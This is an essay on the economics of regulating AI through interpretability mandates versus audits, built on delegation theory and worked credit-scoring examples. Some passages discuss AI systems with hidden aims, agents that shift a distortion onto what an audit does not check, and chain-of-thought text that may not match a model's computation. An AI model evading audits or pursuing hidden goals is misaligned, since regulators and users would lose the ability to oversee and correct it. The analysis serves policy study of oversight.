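# Requiring interpretable AI designs: what the restriction costs and when it pays

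## The question and the economics of limiting an agent's choices

Most AI systems in wide use today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. These numbers come from training on data, not from a programmer, and nobody can read them and say with confidence why the program gave one answer rather than another. A government that wants to control what these systems do therefore has a problem that food and building inspectors mostly avoid, because its staff can examine a system at length without understanding it.

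The government could respond with a full-transparency mandate, which allows only systems simple enough for the regulator to understand completely. Or it could allow complex systems and inspect them in part, with tests, records and tools that summarise what a system does. A mandate gives the regulator control but rules out every design that is too complex to understand completely, and some of those designs may be better for the public as well as for the company that wants to build them. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off for some time, under the name of delegation.

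Economists call the party that sets the rules and bears the consequences the principal, and the party that makes the choice the agent. Here the principal is a regulator acting for the public, and the agent is the company that develops an AI system. Computer scientists often call the AI system itself an agent, but here the system is what the agent chooses. Misalignment is the gap between what the principal wants and what the agent, or the system it builds, pursues. A bank is misaligned with its supervisor if its credit score lets in riskier borrowers than the supervisor thinks prudent. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developer was aiming for accuracy is misaligned with the developer. The first-best is the outcome the principal would get with full information and full control, and the welfare loss of a rule is how far its outcome falls short of the first-best. *Unpacking the Black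 Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) sets up the regulator's choice in these terms for software that scores borrowers, job applicants and patients.

Four terms describe what a regulator might allow or forbid. An interpretable architecture is a design whose workings people can read directly, such as a scoring formula with six variables or a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is a summary of a complex system that a separate tool produces afterwards, such as a list of the inputs that moved a credit score the most. Because the summary leaves things out, two systems that behave differently can have the same explanation. Many language models, the systems behind chatbots, write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An inspector can read this text, though it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Latent reasoning takes place in a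 model's internal numbers and is never written out, so an inspector has no text to check.

### Two meanings of "second-best"

The phrase "second-best" turns up often in arguments about rules of this kind, and it has two meanings that are easy to run together.

Blattner and colleagues describe a well-designed audit tool as a second-best solution. In contract theory, that means the best outcome a principal can reach given what she cannot see or control. An insurer, for example, cannot see whether its customers lock their doors, so it settles for the best policy it can write without knowing. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) derives the exact condition under which imperfect information about the agent improves on a contract that depends on the payoff alone. An audit that catches some of what a complex AI system does provides imperfect information in the same sense.

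The other meaning comes from a 1956 article by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. They supposed that some market has a distortion, such as a monopoly price or a badly designed tax, which the government cannot or will not remove, and asked whether the usual rules for efficiency still hold in all the other markets. According to the textbook account in *A Brief History of Second-Best Theory*, they found that in general the rules do not hold. Correcting one distortion can do harm while others remain.

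Taxing a polluting monopolist can leave society worse off, even when the tax equals the damage the pollution does. Suppose buyers will pay 10 − Q for the Qth unit of a factory's product, and each unit costs 2 to make and does 2 worth of damage to the neighbours. Society does best at 6 units, where the price buyers will pay has fallen to 4, the full cost of a unit. The monopolist maximises its profit by making only 4 units, which gives society a net benefit of 16 out of a possible 18. If the government applies the standard remedy, a tax of 2 per unit to match the damage, the monopolist cuts output to 3 and the net benefit falls to 13.5. The tax would be right in a competitive industry, but this monopolist was already making too little, and the tax reduces its output further.

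*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a paper that opposes the whole approach, states the implication: when there are two or more departures from the ideal, nobody can be sure that removing one will help, and adding another might. It dismisses the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The complaint has some merit, because the theorem shows that a correction may backfire but not how to tell when it will.

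The AI industry has several distortions. Its systems are opaque, developers may bear only part of the harm their products do, and a handful of firms are far ahead of the rest. Requiring transparency while leaving the other distortions in place might help or hurt, and we can't tell which from Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. Someone who invokes "the second best" against a full-transparency mandate could be making either of two arguments. The first is that partial reforms sometimes go wrong, which is true of any reform and counts for little on its own. The second, from contract theory, is that a particular alternative does better than the mandate under the same limits on information. That claim needs a model and some numbers, and the theory of delegation provides the model.

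### The delegation problem

Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in work of 1977 and 1984. A principal has to entrust a decision to an agent who knows more about the circumstances than she does and whose interests differ from hers. She cannot pay the agent to choose well. She can only announce in advance which decisions she will permit, which economists call the delegation set. The agent then observes the circumstances and picks the decision in the set that suits him best. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) point out that the principal can use the agent's information only by giving him discretion, but that discretion also lets him tilt the decision in his own favour.

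Let θ be the circumstances (the "state"), y the decision and D the delegation set. In each state, the agent picks y*(θ), the decision in D that he likes best. The principal chooses D to maximize her own average payoff from y*(θ) across all possible states. The agent has no discretion if D contains only one decision, and full discretion if it contains every possible decision. A rule on AI design also defines a delegation set, which consists of the designs that a developer may build.

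The assumption that there are no payments is often realistic for regulators. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner 2018) gives the example of a legislature that cannot pay a committee for drafting a better bill, and notes that payments from a monopolist to its regulator may be illegal. A regulator of AI can fine a company that breaks a rule, but it can rarely set rewards precisely enough to align the company's private judgement about the best design with the public interest.

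Holmström solved the problem under the assumptions of the worked example below and found that the best delegation set is an interval, so the agent may choose anything up to some limit. In 1991, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended the result to agents whose bias changes with the circumstances. According to Ball and Gao, they found that an interval remains best unless the bias is very sensitive to the circumstances, in which case the principal should offer just two options. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek characterised the best set for a much wider class of cases. They gave conditions under which an interval is best and showed that these hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough. They applied the theory to regulating a monopolist with private information, among other cases, long before anyone proposed applying it to AI.

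### A worked example

Let y be the complexity of the design that a developer builds, on some scale, and let θ be the complexity that would serve the public best. The value of θ depends on things the developer knows and the regulator does not, such as how hard the task is and how much accuracy a simple model gives away on it. As far as the regulator can tell, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The regulator's loss is (y − θ)², so that small misses cost little and large ones a good deal. The developer always wants b more complexity than the public does, perhaps because it collects the extra revenue and bears only part of the extra risk, and its own loss is (y − θ − b)². The number b measures the misalignment. (These are Holmström's standard assumptions. The reading in terms of complexity is an illustration, and a single number is a crude stand-in for the design of an AI system.)

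If the regulator allows no discretion, the best it can do is fix y at the midpoint, 1/2. Its average loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, when θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

With full discretion, the developer builds θ + b in every state. The design adjusts fully to the facts but is always too complex by b, so the loss is b².

Between these lies a ceiling, or cap, at some level c. The developer builds θ + b whenever that is below the ceiling and builds c when it is not. Averaging over the states gives the regulator a loss of

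b²c − (2/3)b³ + (1 − c)³/3,

provided that c is at least b. A small rise in the ceiling changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. That is the best ceiling, and putting it back into the formula gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

A more intuitive argument gives the same answer. The ceiling affects the outcome only when θ is above c − b, since in all other states the developer's preferred design is already below it. In the states where the ceiling matters, the developer always builds c, so the regulator is in effect choosing the design and should choose the one that suits those states best on average. Ball and Gao state this as the general condition for the best ceiling. In the example, the ceiling matters for θ between 1 − 2b and 1, and the average of those values is 1 − b.

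Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no other rule does better under these assumptions. They studied arbitrators, who hear from an informed party and impose a decision. The optimal arbitrator lets that party have any decision it likes up to 1 − b or 1/2, whichever is higher. They also allowed for rules that involve chance, and found that randomness harms the principal more than it helps.

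| Misalignment b | Loss, no discretion | Loss, full discretion | Best ceiling | Loss, best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

Full discretion beats no discretion only when b² is less than 1/12 (b below 0.289). With the best ceiling in place, discretion is worth allowing until b reaches 0.5. At that point the developer wants a design at the ceiling even in the lowest state, so it always builds the same design and its knowledge goes unused.

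So a partial limit can be better than either a free hand or a fixed design. When b = 0.3, a regulator choosing only between those two would choose the fixed design and lose 0.083, whereas a ceiling at 0.7 would reduce the loss to 0.054. The developer would also be better off with the ceiling, so the strict rule excludes an outcome that both sides prefer. The developer's average loss is 1/12 + b² = 0.173 under the fixed design and (8/3)b³ = 0.072 under the best ceiling.

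How much a ceiling adds depends on b. When b is 0.1, nearly all of the improvement comes from letting the developer choose, and the ceiling reduces the already small loss by only another 13 per cent. When b is 0.4, the best ceiling improves on a fixed design by about a tenth. The ceiling's advantage over the better of the two extremes, a fixed design and free choice, is largest at intermediate values of b, around the point where a regulator would otherwise find it hard to choose between them.

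The level of the ceiling also matters a great deal. The loss under a ceiling at c minus the loss under full discretion is (1 − c − 2b)(1 − c + b)²/3. This is positive whenever c is below 1 − 2b, so a ceiling below that level is worse than no rule. For b = 0.1 the threshold is 0.8, so a regulator that trusts the developer's aims fairly well has little room to err by setting the ceiling too low.

A full-transparency mandate would set the ceiling at the most complex design that the regulator's staff can read, a level with no particular connection to 1 − b. Suppose that level is 0.3. If b is 0.1, the regulator loses 0.117 under the mandate and 0.010 with no rule. Even fixing the design at 1/2 would be better than the mandate. If b is 0.4, the regulator loses 0.123 under the mandate and 0.160 with no rule, so the mandate helps, though a ceiling at 0.6 would help more. With the ceiling at 0.3,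 the mandate is better than no rule once b exceeds about 0.35.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the mandate, because it counts the limit on complexity but leaves out the benefit of being able to read the result. A regulator that understood every permitted design could also object to particular choices within the permitted range, and so remove some of the misalignment that the developer's freedom would otherwise cause. How much it could remove depends partly on what people can check in a simple model in practice, which can't be calculated from the limit on complexity.

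### How far the result carries

The case for a partial limit rests on assumptions, and economists have found out what happens when some of them fail.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the regulator can say how likely the different states are. Its principal knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1, and she judges a rule by its loss in the worst possible state. By this standard the fixed ceiling loses its advantage. In the example, the ceiling has no effect at low values of θ, where the developer still overshoots by b, so the worst-case loss is b², the same as under full discretion. He and colleagues prove that no fixed delegation set can have a worst-case loss below the smaller of b² and 1/4. Full discretion is therefore optimal when b is 1/2 or less, and no discretion is optimal when b is greater.

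Because AI is a new technology, its regulator plausibly has no sound basis for estimating how often complex designs will be the best ones. If so, the argument for a fixed partial limit is weaker than it appears from the table.

A partial limit becomes useful again if the principal can randomise. In He and colleagues' example b is 1/2, so the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 1/4. Suppose instead that the principal imposes the single decision 1/4 with probability 1/3, and lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. The strict rule does well when θ is low and badly when it is high, and the permissive rule does the opposite, so mixing them reduces the worst-case loss to 3/16. The best rule overall always allows a low default decision, never allows a band of decisions above it, and sets random limits on a range of higher decisions beyond that band. This rule reduces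 the worst-case loss from 0.160 to about 0.126 when b is 0.4, but makes almost no difference when b is 0.1.

It is hard to imagine a legislature choosing its AI law by lottery, but the default and the forbidden band would be easier to apply to AI. Such a rule would always permit a simple design, and would also permit designs well above it in complexity, but nothing in between. The agent would leave the default only when the state was high enough to make a large jump worthwhile. It is unclear whether regulators could define such a band for real AI systems, and He and colleagues' own examples are company investment budgets and university salary offers.

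The standard model also assumes that the agent already knows the state. AI developers mostly do not. They learn which designs work by spending money on research, and they have less reason to spend it if the rule leaves them nothing to decide. Ball and Gao change the model so that the agent starts out ignorant and chooses how hard to try to learn the state. Discretion then has a second benefit, since it gives the agent a motive to learn. If the bias is small enough, the best rule contains a gap around the decision that the agent would take if he had learned nothing. Because he can't fall back on that decision, he works harder to become informed. For some costs of research, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because the difference in their preferences makes the gap less harmful to her. This suggests that the table understates the loss from a fixed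 design in a field where much of the relevant knowledge does not yet exist, though it does not imply that developers should be free to build anything.

When agents do know the state, a larger bias still calls for a tighter limit. In Ball and Gao's version of the standard problem, which allows for many loss functions and state distributions, the best ceiling falls whenever the agent's bias rises in every state. This is probably the most robust practical advice in the literature, but a regulator can follow it only with some idea of how large the bias is.

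The standard theory also assumes that the principal can tell whether a decision belongs to the permitted set. That is easy for a budget or a price but may not be for a complex AI system, since two designs can look the same to an inspector and behave differently in use. Blattner and colleagues build their model around this difficulty by letting the regulator restrict only a simplified description of the system.

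### Not knowing the facts and not knowing the aim

A regulator can be ignorant in two ways that the word "uncertainty" tends to blur.

State uncertainty is the regulator's ignorance of the facts that determine which design is best. The greater it is, the more the regulator loses by fixing the design. In the worked example, state uncertainty is the spread of θ. Suppose the spread doubles, so that θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, while b stays at 0.4. A fixed design now loses 0.333, four times as much as before. Full discretion still loses 0.160, because the developer sees θ however widely it varies and overshoots by the same amount. Full discretion is therefore now better than a fixed design, but the best ceiling still beats both, with a loss of 0.117.

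Hidden-aim uncertainty is ignorance of what a finished system will pursue. The closest equivalent in the example is a regulator that does not know b. If nine designs in ten are perfectly aligned, with b equal to 0, and the tenth has b equal to 1, the average misalignment is 0.1, the same as in the first row of the table. But the loss under full discretion depends on the average of b², which is also 0.1. That is ten times the 0.010 in the table and more than the 0.083 loss under a fixed design. Rare, large misalignment therefore does far more damage than mild misalignment spread evenly over every case with the same average. Leaving the developer free becomes riskier as the regulator knows less about the system's aims.

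A ceiling can still be useful when the principal does not know the agent's bias. Tanner shows that a single cap remains the best rule for a sufficiently risk-averse principal, and He and colleagues' worst-case rule requires only an upper bound on the bias. But in these models the agent knows his own bias and chooses accordingly. The developer of an AI system may not know what the system will pursue, and may find out only after it is in use, if at all. Delegation is worthwhile because the agent knows something that the principal does not. A developer may know little or nothing more than the principal about a system's hidden aims, and then the usual reason for giving the developer latitude does not apply to the risk that matters most.

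People disagree about a full-transparency mandate largely because they have different kinds of ignorance in mind. A strict limit on complexity looks wasteful to someone thinking of a bank's credit score, where the developer's motive, profit, is fairly well understood but the regulator does not know which of several hundred variables predict default. The same limit looks prudent to someone thinking of a highly capable system that might be pursuing an end nobody intended, when the regulator, and possibly the developer, has no reliable way to find out what that end is. These two people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the mandate. The difficult cases are systems new and powerful enough that both kinds of ignorance are large, because the regulator then has more to lose both from forbidding a good design and from permitting a bad one.

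## The view that a full-transparency rule wastes more than it saves

An opponent of a full-transparency mandate can accept that developers will design complex systems to serve their own interests, and still argue that this harms the public less than banning every system the regulator cannot interpret. Blattner and colleagues make this argument most precisely, for software that turns the facts in a person's file into a single score.

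Their model keeps the delegation set-up, except that the principal can set limits only on a short description of the system.

### What the principal controls and what she leaves to the agent

The agent chooses a prediction function f, which takes a file x and returns a number f(x), such as the chance that an applicant will miss a payment. His loss is the average squared error. Without restrictions, he would choose A(x), the average outcome among people with file x. The principal has a different ideal function, P(x), and her loss is the average of (f(x) − P(x))² over the population. Misalignment is therefore the function A − P, rather than the single number b used in the delegation example, and it may be zero for most people and large for a few.

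The description is a linear regression. The principal names a few variables, and a standard calculation finds the weighted sum of those variables that comes closest to f(x) on average. She sees only the weights. She announces the weights she will accept, and the agent can build any function whose regression produces them. She checks that the weights match before the system goes into use.

Any function splits into the part that the description captures and a remainder. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that the principal gets her preferred weights in the described part, while the agent keeps exactly the remainder he would have chosen with no rule. This is because the remainder in a regression is uncorrelated with the variables in the description. The agent's squared error is therefore the sum of an error in the described part and an error in the remainder, so he has no reason to change the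 remainder when the principal dictates the described part.

In this model, a full-transparency mandate allows only weighted sums of a few variables. That leaves no remainder, so the principal picks every weight and the misalignment disappears. But she also loses any part of her ideal function that such a sum cannot express.

Theorem 1 compares what is left over in the two cases. Allowing complex functions, with an audit, is better for the principal exactly when

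average of (A − P − best fit)² < average of (P − best fit)².

The best fit on the left is the weighted sum of the audited variables that comes closest to A − P, and the best fit on the right is the weighted sum of the permitted variables that comes closest to P. A complex design is therefore better when the difference between the two parties' targets is easier to explain with the audited variables than the principal's own target is with the permitted ones. The size of the misalignment does not decide this alone. A large disagreement does no harm if the audit captures it, and a small one can make a simple design better if a simple formula already achieves nearly everything the principal wants.

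### Two facts about a borrower

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the smallest case that shows the trade-off. It uses two unrelated yes-or-no facts about each person, one true of half the population and the other of 30 per cent. Their paper gives the weights as symbols, so the values that follow are illustrative.

Suppose a lender predicts the chance that an applicant will miss a payment. Half of the applicants have defaulted before, and 30 per cent use most of their credit limit ("heavy card use"). The regulator worries about recessions and wants scores that would be right in one. Its ideal score is 0.3 for anyone with a clean record. For people who have defaulted before, it is 0.5 if they use their cards lightly and 0.9 if they use them heavily. With x₁ for past default and x₂ for heavy card use, this is

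P(x) = 0.46 + 0.32(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.2(x₂ − 0.3) + 0.4(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.3).

The last term is an interaction. It is there because heavy card use is a warning sign only in people who have defaulted before.

The simple rule lets the lender use only past default. The regulator sets the score at 0.3 for applicants with clean records and at 0.62, the group's average, for past defaulters. Among past defaulters, light users get a score 0.12 too high and heavy users get one 0.28 too low. The average squared error over all applicants is 0.0168. The formula gives the same figure as 0.21 × 0.2² + 0.0525 × 0.4², where 0.21 and 0.0525 are the variances of the card-use term and the interaction. Leaving out either term adds 0.0084 to the error.

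Suppose instead that the lender can build any model it likes, subject to an audit that covers only past default. The lender forecasts for ordinary times, so it puts less weight on card use than the regulator does. Call the difference d and, for simplicity, assume they agree on everything else. By Proposition 1, the model uses the lender's preferred weight on card use, and the regulator loses 0.21d². If d is 0.1, the loss is 0.0021, an eighth of the loss under the simple rule. If d is 0.4, the loss is 0.0336, twice that under the simple rule. The two policies produce equal losses when d is about 0.28.

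The break-even point is larger than the regulator's own weight of 0.2 because forbidding the variable sets its weight to zero, already an error of 0.2, and also discards the interaction, on which the two sides agree. The ban would therefore help only if the lender wanted a weight below −0.08, which would count heavy card use as a mildly good sign, or a weight more than double the right one. Blattner and colleagues conclude more generally that complexity limits are a mistake unless the misalignment is about as large and as complicated as the principal's target itself.

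The example is unfavorable to the mandate, though. A tree with three branches (clean record, past default with light card use, past default with heavy card use) reproduces the regulator's ideal exactly, and any official could read it. The ban causes a large loss here because "simple" means a weighted sum of one variable. Even a sum of both variables, with no interaction, would lose only 0.0084, and the break-even disagreement would fall to 0.2 if the audit still covered past default alone. By Theorem 1, the quantity that matters is the part of the target that a readable model has to leave out. The strength of the whole argument depends on how large that part is for real tasks, which is an empirical question.

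### Where to point the audit

An audit of past default is a poor choice here because the lender and the regulator agree about past default. By Theorem 2, the best description leaves as little of A − P unexplained as possible, so the description should focus on the misalignment rather than the system's average behaviour. In the example, the regulator should therefore audit card use. The lender then has to adopt the regulator's weight of 0.2 but keeps control of the parts on which they agree. The loss falls to zero whatever the value of d.

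Many explanation tools instead identify the variables that account for most of the variation in a system's output. Blattner and colleagues call such a tool an agnostic explainer, as opposed to a targeted one. In the example, past default contributes 0.0256 to the variance of the lender's scores, and card use contributes at most 0.0084 for any d up to 0.4. An agnostic explainer would therefore give an accurate report on past default, but the regulator would learn nothing about card use, which is the only thing in dispute.

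| Disagreement d | Regulator's loss: simple model | Regulator's loss: audit of past default | Regulator's loss: audit of card use | Lender's loss: simple model | Lender's loss: audit of card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0168 | 0.0021 | 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0021 |
| 0.2 | 0.0168 | 0.0084 | 0 | 0.0084 | 0.0084 |
| 0.3 | 0.0168 | 0.0189 | 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0189 |
| 0.4 | 0.0168 | 0.0336 | 0 | 0.0168 | 0.0336 |

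The two right-hand columns show the same policies from the lender's side. When the disagreement is below 0.2, both parties prefer the targeted audit to the ban. Above 0.2, the lender prefers the ban, because it would rather ignore card use than use it as the regulator wants. So a developer whose interests conflict seriously with the regulator's may prefer a simplicity rule to a targeted audit.

A targeted audit removes the whole loss only if it covers every way in which the regulator and lender disagree. In the 2021 version of the paper, Blattner and colleagues show that the principal can reach her first-best outcome when the audit reports at least as many numbers as the misalignment has independent dimensions. If the lender also disagrees about the interaction, by 0.4, an audit of card use does not cover that disagreement, and the regulator loses 0.0084, still half the loss under the simple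 rule. But a regulator that can process five numbers can correct only about five kinds of distortion.

Concerns about discrimination fit the same scheme. Suppose that a higher score is better for the person, and that the regulator dislikes a gap between the average scores of a majority and a minority group, with a penalty of λ for each unit of gap. Blattner and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the regulator wanting an adjusted score, in which someone whose file marks them as certainly in the minority scores λ/(2m(1 − m)) higher than an otherwise similar person who is certainly in the majority, where m is the majority's share of the population. With λ at 0.05 and m at 0.8, the adjustment is about 0.16. The scores the parties want then differ only according to group membership, so the best audit uses the variables that best predict membership, even if they predict the outcome poorly.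 If the files record membership directly, that one variable is enough.

Punishing bad results is not a full substitute for inspecting the model, because results alone do not show whether a lender behaved badly. A bank with many defaults may have lent recklessly, or it may have lent sensibly just before a recession. Harsh penalties for bad results also push even well-behaved lenders to turn away every risky applicant. Blattner and colleagues accept that fines for bad outcomes are a useful supplement that further weakens the case for complexity limits, but information about outcomes comes late. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, add that software offers a chance to intervene that human judgement does not. Unlike a loan officer's judgement, a trained model is complete and can be examined before its first decision, so regulators can test it on the cases they care about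 before any harm occurs.

### When the parties differ only about whom the system serves

A simplicity rule creates misalignment when the principal and the agent agree on the right prediction for every individual but care about different populations. Statisticians call this difference in populations covariate shift. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool from a vendor, who built it to do well on the vendor's own sample of patients.

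Suppose the chance of some disease is 0.1, plus 0.1 for people with high blood pressure and 0.3 for people with a heart condition. Suppose also that 30 per cent of patients in the vendor's sample have a heart condition, compared with 60 per cent in the hospital. If the vendor may use both conditions to predict the disease, the best prediction for each patient is their true risk, which is the same in both populations. The hospital therefore gets the tool it would have built for itself.

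Suppose a rule allows the vendor to use only blood pressure. The vendor's best score for a patient with normal blood pressure is 0.19, because the vendor has to average over patients with and without a heart condition in its own sample. The correct average for the hospital is 0.28. Every score is 0.09 too low, so the tool sends too few patients for tests. The hospital's average squared error is 0.0297, compared with zero for the unrestricted tool. If the hospital could dictate the weights, the bias would disappear, but the error would still be 0.0216 because the tool treats patients with and without a heart condition alike.

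Theorem 1 covers this case too. Under covariate shift, leaving the agent free is better for both parties than any binding complexity limit, whatever the audit examines. This is the strongest result in the paper, and it requires that the vendor's data include every kind of patient the hospital treats, with enough data to estimate the risk of each. If some kinds of patient are missing, the tool can be accurate on the vendor's sample and still predict anything for them. If there is too little data, a flexible model has to give up accuracy for some patients, and these will tend to be the ones who are rare in the vendor's sample, even if they are common in the hospital.

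### What uncertainty has to do with it

The main claim of the paper by Blattner and colleagues has changed in substance between versions. In July 2021, they wrote that the simple rule is inefficient as long as the bias from misalignment is "small relative to the uncertainty about the true state of the world". In July 2023, the condition was that "misalignment is limited and first-best prediction functions are sufficiently complex". The May 2024 version replaces the second half of that condition with the requirement that complex algorithms perform sufficiently better than simple ones. Uncertainty is no longer part of the claim because the proof no longer uses it.

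In the 2021 model, the principal writes her rule before the data arrive. A restriction fixes some parts of the prediction function in advance, and she does best to fix them at the values she expects. Her loss is then the variance of her ideal values for those parts. If she leaves the agent free, her loss is instead her squared disagreement with the agent. Full simplicity is therefore never optimal if the variance exceeds the average squared disagreement in every direction, meaning for every way of combining the scores. This extends the comparison between b² and 1/12 in the delegation example to many dimensions. The principal loses from a restriction only because she doesn't know the state when she writes the rule. If she did, she could write the right weights (0.2 and 0.4 in the lending case) into it.

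The 2021 paper also gives a condition for adding a restriction to a well-aimed audit. Once the audit has dealt with the largest disagreements, a restriction can help only if the largest remaining one is larger than the smallest component of the principal's uncertainty.

In the later versions the principal knows the state from the start, and the proof of Theorem 1 contains no variance of the state. The simple rule still causes a loss, because a formula that uses only past default leaves out card use, even when everybody knows what weight card use should have. Blattner and colleagues assumed that the principal knows the state to separate the effects of complexity from those of private information.

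The two versions therefore support different arguments, one about a regulator that does not know what the best system looks like and the other about a best system too complex for a simple formula. Both problems can occur together. If the right weight on card use in the lending example is uncertain, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the lender learns it from its data, the simple rule loses 0.0189 instead of 0.0168, and the break-even disagreement rises from 0.28 to 0.30. As in the delegation example, state uncertainty strengthens the case for leaving the agent free.

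In a smaller change, targeted audits achieve "first-best solutions" in the 2021 abstract but only second-best ones in the later abstracts. In the 2021 version, the audit could report any weighted combination of scores, so the principal could build one number that measured exactly the disagreement she cared about. In the later versions, she has to choose from the variables in the file, which may capture that disagreement only in part.

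### How well the assumptions hold

The assumptions fit a lender with years of repayment records, but several fail for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which people use for anything from drafting contracts to writing software.

Because of quadratic loss, the agent leaves the remainder alone when the principal constrains the rest, but an agent with other aims might not. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of missing a payment is below 0.5, earns most of its fees from heavy card users, and cares only about who gets approved. It can score past defaulters who use their cards heavily at 0.45 and other past defaulters at 0.69. The average for past defaulters is still 0.62, so an audit of past default finds nothing wrong, even though the lender has approved the riskiest people in the pool. Blattner and colleagues expect their results to carry over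 broadly to yes-or-no decisions if the regulator audits the decisions themselves. That audit would catch this lender, since the regulator would see approvals where it wanted none. But the example shows that an agent with other aims can move a distortion to something the audit doesn't check, which Proposition 1 rules out under quadratic loss.

Squared error also understates rare disasters. When scores run from 0 to 1, no single squared error can exceed 1, so misconduct in one case out of 100,000 adds at most 0.00001 to the average. That is about right for credit scores, because a single bad score misjudges only one borrower. But a frontier system with access to other computers might do most of its lifetime harm in a single episode, which would barely change an average taken over mostly ordinary cases. The assumption that squared error measures harm clearly fails for frontier systems, and this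 favours the mandate.

The assumption of **a known state** is close to true in lending, where both sides can study what happened to past borrowers. In *black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a working auditor of algorithms, responds to the complaint that outside tests cannot anticipate strange inputs by pointing out that audits use all the historical data the auditor can get. That is a good answer for a lender or an employer, whose future applicants will look much like past ones, but it is weaker for a general-purpose system, because users keep finding new uses that past data do not cover.

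The model also requires the regulator to know how its own ideal function would look in the description, so that it can announce the right weights. In their lending exercise, Blattner and colleagues get those weights by training a complex model to the regulator's preferences on the same data as the lender's. A regulator that cannot interpret a complex model must therefore still be able to build one. A banking supervisor could probably do this or pay someone to do it, but no regulator could train its own frontier system to find out what a well-behaved one would look like.

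The targeted audit depends more on knowing where the conflict lies than on any other assumption. Suppose the regulator audits card use, but the disagreement of 0.4 is over past default. The regulator then loses 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04, more than twice the loss under the simple rule. If the conflict must lie in one of the two variables, the regulator has to be at least 58 per cent sure that it is card use before that audit does better than the ban. This is a mild requirement with two variables, and if the regulator thinks card use is the less likely source of conflict, auditing past default is better than the ban. But if there are 500 variables and the audit can cover only five, a regulator choosing at random would include the right one 1 per cent of the time.

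Bank regulators make their choice knowing that lenders want fees and that some groups have fared badly in credit markets. Blattner and colleagues suggest that a designer worried about bias in her own algorithm could use the same approach and treat the algorithm as her agent. This extends naturally to worries about what an AI system itself pursues, but only if the designer can say in advance how the algorithm is likely to go wrong. She cannot do so under hidden-aim uncertainty, because applying Theorem 2 requires her to describe A − P, and she does not know A.

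The model assumes that the regulator has full control under the simple rule. This is roughly right for a formula with one variable, although a regulator that got the weight on past default wrong by 0.1 would lose another 0.0025. The model also leaves out the cost of checking, which may bias it against the mandate. Gillis and colleagues point out that checking whether a model belongs to a fixed list of simple types may cost a regulator little, whereas a test that depends on the training data can be expensive. They also note that a regulator can save money by inspecting only after something has gone wrong. That is sensible for credit scores, but not for any system whose first serious failure might be very large.

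The trouble with this assumption at the frontier is that a strict mandate would remove the product. Nobody has a formula that can draft a contract or write software and is short enough for a regulator's staff to understand completely. The right-hand side of Theorem 1 would therefore come to nearly the whole value of general-purpose AI, and the mandate would be better only if the disagreement that escapes the audit did harm exceeding that value. Ordinary commercial motives, such as a company's wish to keep its users online for longer, are unlikely to do that much harm. Such harm is more plausible from a system that might pursue something disastrous, but the theorem is of little help there because it measures harm by average squared error and assumes an audit that the principal can aim only if she knows what the system is pursuing.

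## The view that interpretable models give up little accuracy

The case against requiring full transparency is weaker if a readable model performs nearly as well as a complex one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it usually does in fields such as criminal justice, health care and lending. The alternative is to use a black box, a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret, and explain it afterwards. She objects that the explanations can be wrong and that the black box is seldom more accurate.

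An explanation of this sort is a second model that approximates the first. Rudin points out that if it matched the first model everywhere, nobody would need the first model, so it must be wrong somewhere. Even where the two agree, the explanation may give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal record are both correlated with race. Race could therefore have improved the fit of a linear model even if COMPAS never used it.

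Blattner and colleagues could accept all of this, because a targeted audit has to be right only about the points the developer and the regulator disagree on. Rudin's claim about accuracy is a stronger objection to their position.

### Three rules against a commercial score

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, which in practice means tables whose columns are named quantities, such as age or number of arrests. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Hand found more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reach over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

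Rudin's best-known evidence comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for a short list of if-then rules with the best balance of accuracy and length. One of its lists predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares such lists with COMPAS on records collected by ProPublica. The researchers divided the records into ten parts and, for each part, tested a list learned from the other nine. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of arrest. The rule lists were right in 66.5 per cent of cases and COMPAS in 66.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between the ten tests.

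COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1 per cent of the entries wrong, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A short rule, which needs fewer entries, may well therefore compare better with COMPAS in a real court than in a test.

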